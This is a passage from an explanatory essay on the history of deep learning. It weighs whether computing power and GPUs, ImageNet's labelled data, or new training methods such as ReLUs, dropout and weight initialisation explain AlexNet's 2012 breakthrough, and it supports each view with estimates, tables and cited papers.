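$$64{,}000 \times 2 \times 3 \times 167{,}693 \approx 6.4 \times 10^{10}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

For AlexNet, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* gives 750 million multiply-adds per image and 90 passes through 1.2 million images, or 108 million presentations:

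$$7.5 \times 10^{8} \times 2 \times 3 \times 1.08 \times 10^{8} \approx 4.9 \times 10^{17}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

OpenAI's total is slightly lower, at $4.7 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP, probably because of rounding. The training time provides a check on these totals. Each of the two GPUs could do at most $1.58 \times 10^{12}$ FLOP per second, and training took between five and six days, or about 475,000 seconds. OpenAI assumes that the GPUs ran at a third of their top speed, which gives $5.0 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP. This method can easily be wrong by a factor of two, so the close agreement is partly luck, but the order of magnitude is reliable.

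| | Postcode network, 1989 | AlexNet, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply-adds per image | 64,000 | 750 million |
| Training images | 7,291 | 1.2 million |
| Passes through the images | 23 | 90 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 6.4 × 10¹⁰ | about 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Training time | 3 days | 5 to 6 days |
| Average speed (FLOP per second) | about 250,000 | about 1 trillion |

Training AlexNet took nearly eight million times as much computation as training the postcode network. The 1989 workstation trained the postcode network in three days, so it would have needed about 64,000 years to train AlexNet. It would also have run out of memory, because AlexNet's 60 million parameters, at four bytes each, fill 240 megabytes, many times what an ordinary workstation of the time held.

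The factor of eight million is the product of two increases. AlexNet did about 12,000 times as much arithmetic per image, because both the network and the pictures were larger, and it processed about 640 times as many images, counting repeats. The increase in images would have been of little use without ImageNet, so even this calculation does not cleanly separate computing power from data.

AlexNet was also bigger than it needed to be to win. A single network beat the runner-up by eight percentage points, and the half-size version on one GPU would still have won easily. Nobody knows the smallest network that could have beaten the hand-designed systems. If a hundredth of the computation had been enough, the workstation would still have needed 640 years. Hinton estimated that the computers of the 1990s were thousands of times too slow. That is much lower than eight million, perhaps because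 he was thinking of later machines or a less ambitious network. By either figure, no researcher with an ordinary computer could have trained such a network around 1990.

Falling prices alone do not explain the increase in speed. At Schmidhuber's rate, computation becomes about 40,000 times cheaper in 23 years, but AlexNet's two GPUs were about four million times as fast as the workstation. The remaining factor of about 100 is close to the speedup researchers measured when they moved neural networks from ordinary processors to GPUs. The match is rough, since Schmidhuber's rate is an average over 80 years and the two machines did not cost the same. Still, it suggests that the date of the breakthrough depended on the switch to GPUs as well as on the steady fall in the price of computation.

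OpenAI found a similar break in the growth of computation. From 1959 to 2012, the computation behind well-known results doubled about every two years, with little sign of AI's booms and slumps. After 2012, it doubled every 3.4 months. The steady growth before 2012 counts against the idea that more enthusiasm would have produced much larger networks. OpenAI also points out that computation is far easier to measure than data or new ideas, which is a reason for caution because it can look more important than they are simply because it can be measured exactly.

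### How GPUs became usable for neural networks

An ordinary processor, or CPU, has a few powerful cores that work through instructions in order. A GPU has hundreds of simpler cores because video games must calculate the colours of many pixels at once. *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009) described a typical card of the time, Nvidia's GTX 280, which had 240 cores. It used for arithmetic many of the transistors that a CPU uses for control and caching. Such a chip is fast only when the work splits into thousands of similar steps and the data is already on the card. When the researchers multiplied two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, arithmetic took only 0.5% of the roughly 20 milliseconds required, and moving numbers to and from the card's memory took the rest.

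Neural networks suit the limits of GPUs well. A convolutional network does the same calculation at every position in the picture, and its parameters can stay on the graphics card throughout training. In 2005, engineers looking for learning methods to run on GPUs ruled out support vector machines because these methods needed too much memory access, and chose neural networks.

Chellapilla, Puri and Simard put convolutional networks on a GPU the next year, in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing* (2006). They also found a way to turn convolution, which is hard to program efficiently, into matrix multiplication, for which fast software already existed. In the earlier example of a picture four pixels wide and four high, the filter stops at nine places and covers four pixels at each. If a program copies those pixels into a table with nine rows of four, and puts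 the filter's four weights in a column, one matrix product gives all nine values of the feature map. A second filter only adds a second column of weights. The method uses more memory, since the table holds 36 numbers and the picture only 16.

Before Nvidia announced CUDA in 2006, programmers had to express their calculations as instructions for drawing pictures. CUDA let them write short general programs that each run on one of the GPU's execution units. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had scientific uses such as weather forecasting and oil exploration in mind, not neural networks. Understanding AI recounts that the project went badly at first. Nvidia's share price had fallen by 70% by the end of 2008, and downloads of CUDA declined for three years after a peak in 2009. In 2009, Hinton told a thousand machine-learning researchers to buy Nvidia cards, then asked the company for a free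 one, but it refused.

Raina and his colleagues trained networks on unlabelled pictures to compare a GPU with a dual-core CPU running well-tuned software. For a network of 45 million parameters, the GPU processed a million examples in 29 minutes, while the CPU took more than a day. The GPU was about 12 times faster on the smallest network and about 70 times faster on the largest. Several recent networks of this type had only 1.6 to 3.8 million parameters, and the team thought slow computers were partly the reason they were so small. Scherer, Schulz and Behnke, in *Accelerating large-scale convolutional neural networks with parallel graphics multiprocessors* (2010), reported a speed-up of about a hundred times for convolutional networks. They considered ordinary CPUs too slow to train such networks on large sets of high-resolution images.

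If each of AlexNet's two cards was 70 times as fast as a CPU, a single CPU would have needed about 770 days for one training run. That was possible, but research depends on trial and error. Hsu (2025) reports in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* that Krizhevsky spent a year adjusting the network and retraining it on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house. At five or six days per run, he had time for dozens of attempts in that year, which would have been too short for even one run on a single CPU.

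### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argues in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that an idea wins the "hardware lottery" when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks are her main example of an idea that lost for decades. CPUs were slow at the large matrix multiplications that neural networks require, because a CPU has to fetch its data from memory through a single channel. Some companies and laboratories built specialised computers in the 1980s and 1990s, but many of these favoured logic programming, and the few chips for neural networks had no mass market to fund them. The languages that AI students learned, LISP and Prolog, also suited programs made of explicit rules better than neural networks. GPUs, which were developed for video games, later happened to suit neural networks.

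LeCun's group trained the seven-layer LeNet-5 in the 1990s without GPUs, so Hooker goes too far in writing that it "simply wasn't possible" to train networks with multiple layers on CPUs. More accurately, CPUs kept such networks small.

The lottery argument can also undermine the case for neural networks, because if bad luck with hardware explains their failure before 2012, their later success may also have been luck. The engineers' rejection of support vector machines in 2005 shows how a chip can favour one method over another. But luck with GPUs cannot be the whole explanation. In LeCun's 2004 experiments with images of toys, years before CUDA, convolutional networks already beat support vector machines and could handle training sets too large for competing methods.

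The ideas that have lost since then are harder to identify because, as Hooker admits, nobody can easily tell whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Her best candidate is the capsule network, a 2017 design meant to correct weaknesses of convolutional networks. Capsule networks run reasonably well on CPUs but very poorly on GPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) extends the worry to language models, arguing that chips designed around the transformer, the standard architecture, may discourage work on alternatives that would be better in the long run.

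### Why the same GPUs would not have helped AlexNet's rivals

Every team in the 2012 competition could have bought the graphics cards that AlexNet used, since Nvidia sold them to gamers. Access to hardware therefore cannot explain why AlexNet beat the other entries. Some researchers also had far more computing power. In *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, Ranzato, Monga and colleagues (2012) trained a network with a billion connections on 10 million unlabelled pictures, using 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 CPU cores for three days. But the network that changed the field was AlexNet, which was trained on labelled pictures using two cards.

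Defenders of the computing-power view can reply that they are explaining why the breakthrough came in 2012, not why a particular team won. Nobody could have bought such graphics cards in 2002, whatever their method, but anyone could buy them by 2012, and a team whose method could use them won. The other methods could not have gained nearly as much from them. Faster chips would have let Oxford's program finish sooner or take more measurements, but the program learned only in its last step, so it could not have used extra computation to produce better features.

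This reply is convincing, but accepting it means dropping part of the original claim. If GPUs could produce such a leap only for people who worked on neural networks, then the choice of method determined who benefited, and the neglect of neural networks matters again. A team also needed suitable software. Krizhevsky (2009) described his first program in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Object Classification in CUDA*. He had found no other code for the kind of convolution he needed, so he wrote his own, which ran the convolutions 125 to 150 times as fast as a CPU.

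That program is also a better test of the view than the competition, because it combined a convolutional network with a GPU three years before AlexNet. On 60,000 tiny colour pictures in ten categories, the network got about 58% right, while Krizhevsky's best result with other methods was about 65%, so speed alone was not enough. But his network had only one layer of filters and finished training in 20 minutes. AlexNet trained for about 400 times as long, on two GPUs, so in 2009 Krizhevsky had hardly begun to use the computation available to him.

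A larger network would have needed more pictures as well. The postcode network of 1989 was already limited by its number of examples, even on a much slower machine. It misclassified only 10 of the 7,291 digits it trained on but 102 of the 2,007 it had not seen, so a faster computer could have done little to improve it without more examples.

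## The view that labelled images were the missing ingredient

In 2007 Fei-Fei Li, a new professor at Princeton, decided that computer vision needed more examples more urgently than better algorithms. She was not thinking of neural networks. Li and Krishna (2022), in *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars*, recall that most of the field focused on models, while her group assumed that even the best algorithm would do badly on new pictures if its training data did not reflect the real world. The vision researcher Alexei Efros also recalls, in the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Data Is Unreasonably Effective, and There Is Plenty of It to Explore*, that data got little respect and that anyone who wanted to publish had to come up with a new algorithm.

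If Li was right, neither a more open-minded field nor a faster computer would have produced AlexNet much earlier, because the labelled images needed to train it did not exist.

### How Li's group built ImageNet

Li had already built a well-known dataset, Caltech-101, by searching for pictures on Google and checking about 9,000 of them herself over a few months. This time she had in mind an estimate that people recognise about 30,000 kinds of object. She turned for a list of categories to WordNet, a database that groups English nouns into sets of synonyms and arranges them in a hierarchy, so that "husky" comes under "working dog" and "dog". According to Princeton Engineering, she learned of WordNet from Christiane Fellbaum, one of its builders, and named her project after it.

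*ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) describes how the group collected pictures with a program that sent the synonyms for each category to several image search engines. Each engine returned at most about a thousand results per query, so the program also tried longer phrases, such as "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound", and translations into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This gave more than 10,000 candidates per category on average, but most were wrong. For mammals, *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things* (Li, 2010) put the average share of correct pictures at 26%, ranging from 80% for the bottlenose dolphin to 1% for the fanaloka, a small carnivore from Madagascar.

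People therefore had to check every picture, and Li first planned to hire students. She assumed 40,000 categories with 10,000 candidates each, three checks per picture and a speed of two pictures per second:

$$\frac{40{,}000 \times 10{,}000 \times 3}{2} = 6 \times 10^{8}\ \text{seconds} \approx 19\ \text{years}.$$

Other versions of the estimate give 18 or 20 years, all for one person working without sleep. The total is about 167,000 hours of work, which 80 full-time students could have finished in a year, so the main obstacle was finding and paying that many people. Li (2013), in *Large-Scale Visual Recognition Powered by Big Data and Big Crowd*, put the cost at more than $2 million, or about $12 an hour.

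The group next tried to let algorithms do part of the selection. It gave this up because, as Li and Deng explain in *Where have we been?*, a dataset selected by algorithms can only be as good as the best algorithms of its time. In the summer of 2008, the group discovered Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace. ImageNet had no pictures in July 2008, 3 million in December and 11 million by April 2010. By 2013, according to Li, more than 50,000 workers had looked at 160 million pictures and made 550 million yes-or-no decisions, an average of more than three per picture. The group kept fewer than one picture in ten.

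Some workers made mistakes or ignored the instructions, and even careful workers disagreed about the harder categories. Deng and colleagues therefore asked at least ten people to vote on a sample of pictures from each category, and used the results to calculate how likely a label was to be correct given the votes for and against it. Two votes in favour and none against meant a 97% chance that a picture really showed a cat, but only an 83% chance that it showed a Burmese cat. For the remaining pictures, the program collected votes until the probability was high enough. The group also added a quiz on the definitions, because some workers did not read them and WordNet's meanings can be surprising. For example, one sense of "keyboard" is a set of hooks for hanging up keys. Independent checkers went through 80 categories and found that 99.7% of the pictures were correctly labelled.

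The first version of ImageNet, with 3.2 million pictures in 5,247 categories, appeared at the CVPR conference in 2009. The organisers assigned it to a poster session rather than a talk. According to Understanding AI, a mentor had told Li two years earlier that she had "taken this idea way too far".

### Why a large network needs so many examples

A curve with ten adjustable coefficients can pass exactly through almost any ten points, including points distorted by measurement error, and may swing wildly between them. A large network can overfit in a similar way. If the examples do not determine its parameters, it can memorise the training pictures by accidental details, such as the lawn behind a particular dog, and learn little about dogs.

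In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton measured the information in the training labels in bits. Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 possibilities, so a label that picks one of 1,000 categories carries about ten bits. The 1.2 million labels supply about 12 million bits, or one for every five of AlexNet's 60 million parameters. This was too little to prevent considerable overfitting.

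The same calculation gives much worse ratios for the datasets researchers used before ImageNet. PASCAL VOC, in the table below, was the leading yearly test of object recognition, and CIFAR-10 is the set of tiny pictures on which Krizhevsky had tried his first GPU program. The totals for the three older sets include test pictures, so the real ratios were even worse.

| Dataset | Images | Categories | Images per category | AlexNet parameters per bit of label |
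|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 | 9,144 | 101 | 90 | 990 |
| PASCAL VOC 2010 | 19,737 | 20 | 990 | 700 |
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 | 10 | 6,000 | 300 |
| ImageNet competition, 2012 | 1.28 million | 1,000 | 1,280 | 5 |
| All of ImageNet, 2011 | 15 million | 22,000 | 680 | 0.3 |

ImageNet's advantage was its number of categories, rather than the number of pictures in each. PASCAL VOC had nearly as many pictures per category as the ImageNet competition, and CIFAR-10 had more, although its pictures were only 32 pixels square. Having more categories helps a convolutional network because all the categories share its lower layers, so a picture of a lorry also helps to train the filters that the network uses to recognise dogs.

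Counting bits is only a rough guide, since a network's parameters are not independent and the training method affects how the network uses them. AlexNet's makers also created more training examples from each picture. They shrank every photograph to 256 by 256 pixels and trained on random 224-by-224 sections and their mirror images. With 32 possible shifts in each direction, this gave 32 × 32 × 2 = 2,048 versions of each picture. The versions were so similar that they helped far less than 2,048 new photographs would have, but without them the team would have had to use a much smaller network.

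### Experiments on the amount of data

The best evidence for the data view comes from a test in which researchers changed the training data but not the network. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), a network similar to AlexNet reached 46.5% accuracy on Caltech-101 when trained only on that dataset. When the researchers first trained it on ImageNet, then trained only a new final classifier on Caltech-101, it reached 86.5%, more than the best earlier system. Only 44 of the 9,144 pictures in Caltech-101 were also in ImageNet.

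LeCun's 2008 network scored 20% on the same dataset without extra pictures. Better methods and larger networks thus raised the score of convolutional networks from 20% to 46.5%, still below the 59% that a system with fixed features had reached in 2008. Training on ImageNet as well added another 40 points. The experiment did not test the old network with the new data, so the credit cannot be divided exactly, but the figures show that the modern network would have lost to the fixed-feature system without ImageNet.

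*How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014) reports the results of training AlexNet's design on between 1 and 1,300 pictures per category. With 5 to 100 per category, or up to 100,000 in all, the network did no better than chance. This is not strong support for the data view, because the cause was a failure of training to converge rather than ordinary overfitting, and a more careful training procedure might have got something out of 100,000 pictures. Accuracy hardly rose between 1,000 and 1,300 pictures per category, and the paper concludes that much more data would not have significantly helped a network of this design.

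Krizhevsky and colleagues also trained a network on all 15 million pictures and then adjusted it to the competition. Its error rate was 16.6%, compared with 18.2% for their standard network. This was a small gain from twelve times as many pictures, and the data may not account for all of it, because the network also had an extra layer. The competition's training set was apparently about as large as AlexNet could use.

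The amount of data a network needs also depends on the method. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018) reports that later networks could learn to tell types of aircraft apart from only 1,600 pictures, 16 of each type, as well from random weights as after training on ImageNet. Aircraft are a narrow subject, and on other datasets the advantage of training on ImageNet first persisted with more pictures. Still, data was short in 2005 partly because the methods of the time needed more of it.

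### Wissner-Gross's comparison of algorithms and datasets

AlexNet's creators gave the data view its best-known endorsement when they called ImageNet the essential missing ingredient and credited Li's group with a dataset "finally large enough to show what neural networks could really do". They also gave much of the credit to the pioneers of convolutional networks, so they meant that data was what was still missing once the method existed.

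The scientist and entrepreneur Alexander Wissner-Gross extended the claim to AI as a whole in *Datasets Over Algorithms* (Edge, 2016). He compared the ages of the main algorithm and the main dataset behind each of six famous advances.

| Advance | Algorithm and its age | Dataset and its age |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | Hidden Markov model, 10 years | Spoken newspaper articles, 3 years |
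| Deep Blue beats Kasparov, 1997 | NegaScout search, 14 years | 700,000 grandmaster games, 6 years |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | Statistical translation, 17 years | 1.8 trillion words and symbols from the web, under a year |
| Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | Mixture of experts, 20 years | 8.6 million documents, 1 year |
| GoogLeNet recognises objects, 2014 | Convolutional network, 25 years | ImageNet competition, 4 years |
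| DeepMind plays Atari games, 2015 | Q-learning, 23 years | Collection of over 50 games, 2 years |

The algorithms were on average 18 years old and the datasets less than three. Wissner-Gross inferred that datasets may have been the limiting factor, and that algorithms already in the literature may lead to many breakthroughs once the right data is available.

Wissner-Gross's choice of dates favours this conclusion. He dates each algorithm from the first publication of the general idea, but he dates Watson's documents from their latest update, even though they included Wikipedia, which began in 2001. Correcting that date raises the datasets' average age only to about four years. The algorithms' dates matter more. He says GoogLeNet used a "variant" of the convolutional network, but that variant was a new design in 2014. If he had dated it by its latest version, as he dated Watson's documents,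 the algorithm would have been newer than the dataset.

The choice of cases is a more serious problem. All six are successes, so the list cannot show how often a large new dataset leads to nothing. The Tiny Images collection of 2008 had 80 million pictures, more than five times as many as ImageNet, and no comparable breakthrough followed. The list also leaves out computers. Researchers normally use recent machines, and IBM built special chips for Deep Blue, so a third column for hardware would probably show ages as low as those of the datasets. The comparison is good evidence that old ideas can become useful decades later, but it doesn't show whether data or computing power made them useful.

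Wissner-Gross also suggested that, given the right data, existing algorithms and hardware might be enough for machines to pass standard human examinations within a few years. Language models have since done so after training on enormous amounts of text. But they used the transformer, introduced in 2017, and far more computing power than anyone used in 2016.

### What other methods did with the same images

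The main objection to the data view is that ImageNet had been available for three years when AlexNet won. The winners of 2010 and 2011 trained on about 1.2 million pictures, and the error rate fell only from 28.2% to 25.8%. Li herself began to doubt the project. After the second competition, she writes in her memoir, "it was time to start wondering if we'd lost".

Krizhevsky and colleagues made the comparison more exact by testing AlexNet on the 2010 pictures. Its error rate was 17.0%, while the best published result from any other method was 25.7%. Russakovsky and colleagues report that five other teams in the 2012 competition had the same training pictures as AlexNet, and that their error rates ranged from 26.2% to 34.5%.

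The difference between methods was just as clear on a larger part of ImageNet, with about 9 million pictures in 10,000 categories. In 2010, Li's group tried four standard systems, the best of which classified 6.4% of the test pictures correctly. By 2012, other researchers had raised this to 21.9% with hand-designed features, and a version of AlexNet reached 32.6%. The pictures were essentially the same, so these gains came from better methods and more computation.

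Even the paper that introduced ImageNet contained some evidence that the method mattered as well as the number of images. Deng and colleagues compared a program that matched shrunken pictures pixel by pixel with one that matched SIFT features at full resolution. The feature-matching program improved when it had more pictures, as one would expect if labelled images were the missing ingredient. But with only 100 pictures per category, it beat the pixel-matching program that had the whole dataset.

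Some older methods could hardly use more data. Zhu, Vondrick and colleagues (2015), in *Do We Need More Training Data?*, studied programs that find objects by comparing parts of a picture with learned templates of its edges. These stopped improving at about 100 examples per template. A program that built its templates from shared parts did significantly better with the same edge measurements, so the measurements were not what held the others back. By contrast, the convolutional detector in *Fast R-CNN* (2015) continued to improve, from a score of 66.9% to 70.0%, when its makers tripled its training set to 16,500 pictures.

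ImageNet was therefore not sufficient, and its creators did not foresee which method would benefit. Li and Deng list the return of neural networks among the project's "unexpected outcomes". They had also expected researchers to use WordNet's hierarchy, but few did. AlexNet needed ImageNet for its very large number of varied, correctly labelled pictures.

### The web and cheap labour behind the data

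The view that data was the missing ingredient of the 1990s amounts to saying that the web was missing, because ImageNet depended on it. By 2009 the photo-sharing site Flickr held more than 3 billion pictures, which people had taken with digital cameras and uploaded for their own reasons. Researchers could find such pictures easily with search engines and hire people through Mechanical Turk to check them. None of these services existed in 1990, when LeCun's group already had a working network.

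But the web alone did not produce usable training data. Tiny Images also took its categories from WordNet and its pictures from search engines, but without having people check them, and Deng and colleagues estimated that only 10% to 25% of the pictures were clean. Li's group hired workers to check its pictures. Any other laboratory could have hired the same workers. Once Li's group began using them, it collected 3 million pictures in five months. By then the scarce things were the conviction that such a dataset was worth making and the money to pay for it. Li recalls spending two years "on the knife-edge of our finances".

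The web and Mechanical Turk thus explain why ImageNet could not have appeared much before the mid-2000s, and Li's persistence helps explain why it appeared as early as 2009. Medical imaging shows how much ImageNet depended on cheap labour. Labelling scans resembles sorting photographs, but Li and Krishna point out that Mechanical Turk is no help there, because only trained specialists can label a scan and regulations restrict who may see it. Researchers in that field have had to look for methods that need fewer labels.

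## The view that new methods made the difference

AlexNet's rivals in 2012 had the same training images and could have bought the same graphics cards, but the Toronto team used a different method. Convolutional networks were already more than twenty years old, so people who credit ideas for the breakthrough point to several smaller inventions, mostly from the few years before 2012, that let a large network train quickly without overfitting too badly.

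Karpathy's 2022 essay gave most of the credit to infrastructure, but in a remark that the software developer Simon Willison (2024) reposted, he recalled that around 2011 "progress in AI felt constrained primarily by algorithms". He was not sure what he would have done with a computer ten times as big. He changed his mind when OpenAI's language model GPT-3 showed that training a bigger network improved results on many practical tasks. He was recalling an impression from thirteen years earlier, and AlexNet's makers were already short of GPU memory in 2012. Still, algorithms and computing power may both have held back progress, since a bigger computer is of little use to someone whose networks stop improving as they grow, a problem the new methods were meant to fix.

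### AlexNet layer by layer

AlexNet's first layer slides 96 filters across the picture in steps of four pixels, which gives 96 feature maps of 55 by 55 values. After training, these filters respond mainly to edges and stripes in particular directions, or to blobs of colour. Max pooling then shrinks the maps by keeping only the largest value in each small window. Four more convolutional layers follow, with pooling after the second and fifth layers. The 9,216 numbers that remain go into two layers of 4,096 units, each connected to every output of the layer below. The top layer gives 1,000 scores, and a formula called softmax converts them into probabilities that add up to 1.

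The filter sizes in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* determine how the parameters and the arithmetic divide among the layers:

| Layer | Filters or units | Parameters | Share of arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, convolutional | 96 filters, 11 × 11 | 35,000 | 15% |
| 2, convolutional | 256 filters, 5 × 5 | 307,000 | 31% |
| 3, convolutional | 384 filters, 3 × 3 | 885,000 | 21% |
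| 4, convolutional | 384 filters, 3 × 3 | 664,000 | 15% |
| 5, convolutional | 256 filters, 3 × 3 | 442,000 | 10% |
| 6, fully connected | 4,096 units | 37.7 million | 5% |
| 7, fully connected | 4,096 units | 16.8 million | 2% |
| 8, fully connected | 1,000 units | 4.1 million | 1% |

The convolutional layers do more than nine-tenths of the arithmetic with 4% of the parameters. They were the reason the network needed fast GPU code, while the risk of overfitting came mostly from the fully connected layers. Removing any convolutional layer made the results worse, and removing one of the middle ones lowered the accuracy of the network's first guess by about two percentage points. Krizhevsky and his colleagues concluded that depth was important. Their test supports this fairly well, because removing a middle layer hardly changes the number of parameters, although it does reduce computation.

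### What each component was worth

The team listed its changes to the architecture in order of estimated importance and put a simpler activation function first. Older networks passed each unit's sum through an S-shaped curve, either the logistic function or the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which runs from −1 to 1. Both are nearly flat for large inputs, whether positive or negative. On the flat parts, changing a weight hardly changes the output, so backpropagation finds tiny slopes and training slows down. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, computes

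$$f(x) = \max(0, x),$$

and its slope is 1 for every positive input, however large. In a test on CIFAR-10, a four-layer convolutional network with ReLUs reached a training error of 25% six times faster than the same network with tanh units. The team had tuned the step size separately for each version, so the comparison was fair. The factor varied between networks, but ReLUs were always several times faster. If it had been six for AlexNet too, each training run would have taken about a month, and Krizhevsky could have done about a dozen in his year of adjustments instead of about sixty.

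Dropout reduced overfitting in AlexNet. For every training picture, it switches off each unit in the first two fully connected layers with a probability of one half. Because any other unit may be off, each unit has to learn a feature that is useful in many combinations. This also amounts to training a vast number of networks that share their weights. When the program classifies a new picture, it uses all the units but halves their outputs, which roughly averages the predictions of those networks. The two layers contain nearly 90% of AlexNet's parameters, and without dropout the network overfitted substantially. Dropout also doubled the number of training steps, so it used extra computing power to make up for a shortage of data.

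Besides shifting and mirroring the training pictures, the team varied their colours, since an object remains the same object in different light. The computer's ordinary processor altered the pictures while the GPUs trained on the previous batch, so this added no time to the training. For each test picture, the network averaged its predictions over ten sections: the four corners, the centre, and the mirror image of each.

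Response normalisation reduces a unit's output when units at the same position in neighbouring feature maps are strongly active. If $a_i$ is the output in map $i$, the normalised output is

$$b_i = \frac{a_i}{\bigl(2 + 10^{-4}\sum_j a_j^2\bigr)^{0.75}},$$

where the sum covers five adjacent maps. Overlapping pooling uses windows three values wide but only two apart, whereas the windows in earlier networks did not overlap.

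Finally, the team split the network between two GPUs because each GPU had only three gigabytes of memory. Each held half the filters, and the two exchanged data only at certain layers. On every run, the first-layer filters on one GPU became largely sensitive to colour, while those on the other became largely insensitive to it.

| Component | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| ReLUs | Six times faster to 25% training error, on a smaller network |
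| Dropout | No figure, but substantial overfitting without it |
| Varying the colours | First-guess error down by over 1 point |
| Averaging over ten sections | Top-5 error down by 1.3 points |
| Two GPUs | Top-5 error down by 1.2 points |
| Response normalisation | Top-5 error down by 1.2 points |
| Overlapping pooling | Top-5 error down by 0.3 points |

The four effects on top-5 error add up to 4.0 points. Nobody tested whether they are additive, but if they are, a single AlexNet network without them would have had an error rate of about 22%, still four points better than the runner-up. The gain from two GPUs is a gain from size, because the one-GPU network was smaller. The case for new methods therefore rests mainly on ReLUs and dropout, which determined how large a network the team could train. Nobody measured their effect on the final error rate.

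The improvement from 18.2% for one network to the winning 15.3% also had little to do with new ideas. It came from averaging seven networks, a familiar technique, and from training two of them on extra pictures. Ordinary tuning helped too. The abstract of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* on the conference's website gives an error rate of 18.9% on the 2010 pictures, while the paper itself gives 17.0%. The team had presumably kept improving the network after writing the abstract, and the gain of 1.9 percentage points was larger than that from any single component they measured.

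### Why deep networks had been hard to train

ReLUs addressed a problem that had troubled neural networks since the 1980s. Each time backpropagation moves down a layer, it multiplies the slope of the error by a weight and by the slope of the activation function. In a network with a single unit in each of $L$ layers,

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial y_0} = \frac{\partial E}{\partial y_L}\,\prod_{l=1}^{L} w_l\, f'(x_l).$$

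The slope of the logistic curve is never more than ¼, so seven layers with weights of about 1 shrink the gradient by a factor of at least $4^7$, or about 16,000. Fleuret explains in *Deep learning / 5.5. Parameter initialization* that the gradient vanishes exponentially with depth if the weights are badly scaled or the units operate on the flat parts of the curve.

In *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, Glorot and Bengio (2010) recorded the outputs of units during training to find out why deep networks were hard to train. In networks of logistic units, training pushed the outputs of the last hidden layer towards zero almost at once. This happens because the lower layers start with random weights and deliver nothing useful, so the quickest way to reduce the error is to ignore them. But the logistic curve is nearly flat where its output is close to zero,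 so the layers below then receive gradients too small to learn from. A network with four hidden layers eventually recovered, but one with five never did. Tanh units avoid this problem because their curve is steepest where the output is zero.

The customary starting weights were also too small. For a unit with $n$ inputs, researchers usually drew each weight at random between $-1/\sqrt{n}$ and $1/\sqrt{n}$, which gives the weights a variance of $1/(3n)$. The unit adds up $n$ products, so the variance of the signal changes by a factor of about

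$$n \times \frac{1}{3n} = \frac{1}{3}$$

at every layer. The slopes shrink at the same rate on their way down, and after five layers only 1/243 of the variance is left. Glorot and Bengio proposed a variance of $2/(n_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}})$ for the weights, where $n_{\text{in}}$ and $n_{\text{out}}$ are the sizes of the layers they connect. This keeps signals and slopes at roughly the same strength throughout the network, and it takes one line of code.

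They tested the remedy on networks with five hidden layers. The figures below are error rates. The first dataset contains computer-drawn triangles, parallelograms and ellipses, and the last contains small greyscale ImageNet pictures in ten broad categories.

| Units and starting weights | Drawn shapes | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 | Small ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, customary | 82.6% | 2.2% | 57.3% | 70.7% |
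| Tanh, customary | 27.2% | 1.8% | 55.9% | 70.6% |
| Tanh, new | 15.6% | 1.6% | 52.9% | 68.6% |

The improvement on drawn shapes is large, but on photographs the error rate fell by only two to four points and stayed above 50%. None of these networks used convolution. The small convolutional network on which Krizhevsky and his colleagues tested response normalisation had an error rate of 11% on CIFAR-10. It had other advantages, such as ReLUs, but the gap is so large that convolution must have helped far more with photographs than the new starting weights did.

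Convolutional networks had also suffered less from the training problem. Even the popular account of backpropagation's failure made an exception for them, according to Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues in *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, the slides of a 2012 course. AlexNet did not use Glorot and Bengio's rule, which would have given the initial weights in its two largest layers standard deviations of 0.012 and 0.016. Instead, the weights in every layer started from a distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01. Its makers started the added constants in most layers at 1 so that the ReLUs would have positive inputs at first and not be stuck at zero.

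### Layer-by-layer pretraining

Before researchers understood these causes, many thought that deep networks needed a different kind of training. The unsupervised pretraining that Hinton's group introduced in 2006 treats the pixels and the first layer of units as a small network of their own. Given a picture, each unit switches on with a probability that depends on the pixels. The program reconstructs the picture from the units that are on, then calculates the units again from the reconstruction. If $v_i$ is a pixel and $h_j$ a unit, the weight between them changes by

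$$\Delta w_{ij} = \varepsilon\,\bigl(\langle v_i h_j\rangle_{\text{picture}} - \langle v_i h_j\rangle_{\text{reconstruction}}\bigr),$$

where the angle brackets denote averages. The weight rises if the pixel and the unit are active together more often for real pictures than for reconstructions. Once the first layer has settled, the program freezes its weights and uses its outputs as the data for training the next layer. At the end, backpropagation adjusts the whole network with the help of labels.

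In 2009 a pretrained network had an error rate of 23.0% on a standard test of recognising speech sounds, compared with 24.4% for the best earlier system, which averaged several models. In his lecture slides *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*, Hinton gave two explanations for why pretraining helps. One is that backpropagation starts with layers that already detect useful features, so it only has to make small corrections. The other is that pictures contain much more information than labels, so a network can learn most of what it needs from unlabelled pictures and use labels only for the final adjustment.

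If the first explanation is right, units that are easier to train should make pretraining unnecessary. If the second is right, more labels should do so. Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011), in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, varied the units and used datasets of very different sizes, with these error rates:

| Dataset | Training examples | ReLU, pretrained | ReLU, not pretrained | Tanh, pretrained | Tanh, not pretrained |
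|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 50,000 | 1.20% | 1.43% | 1.16% | 1.57% |
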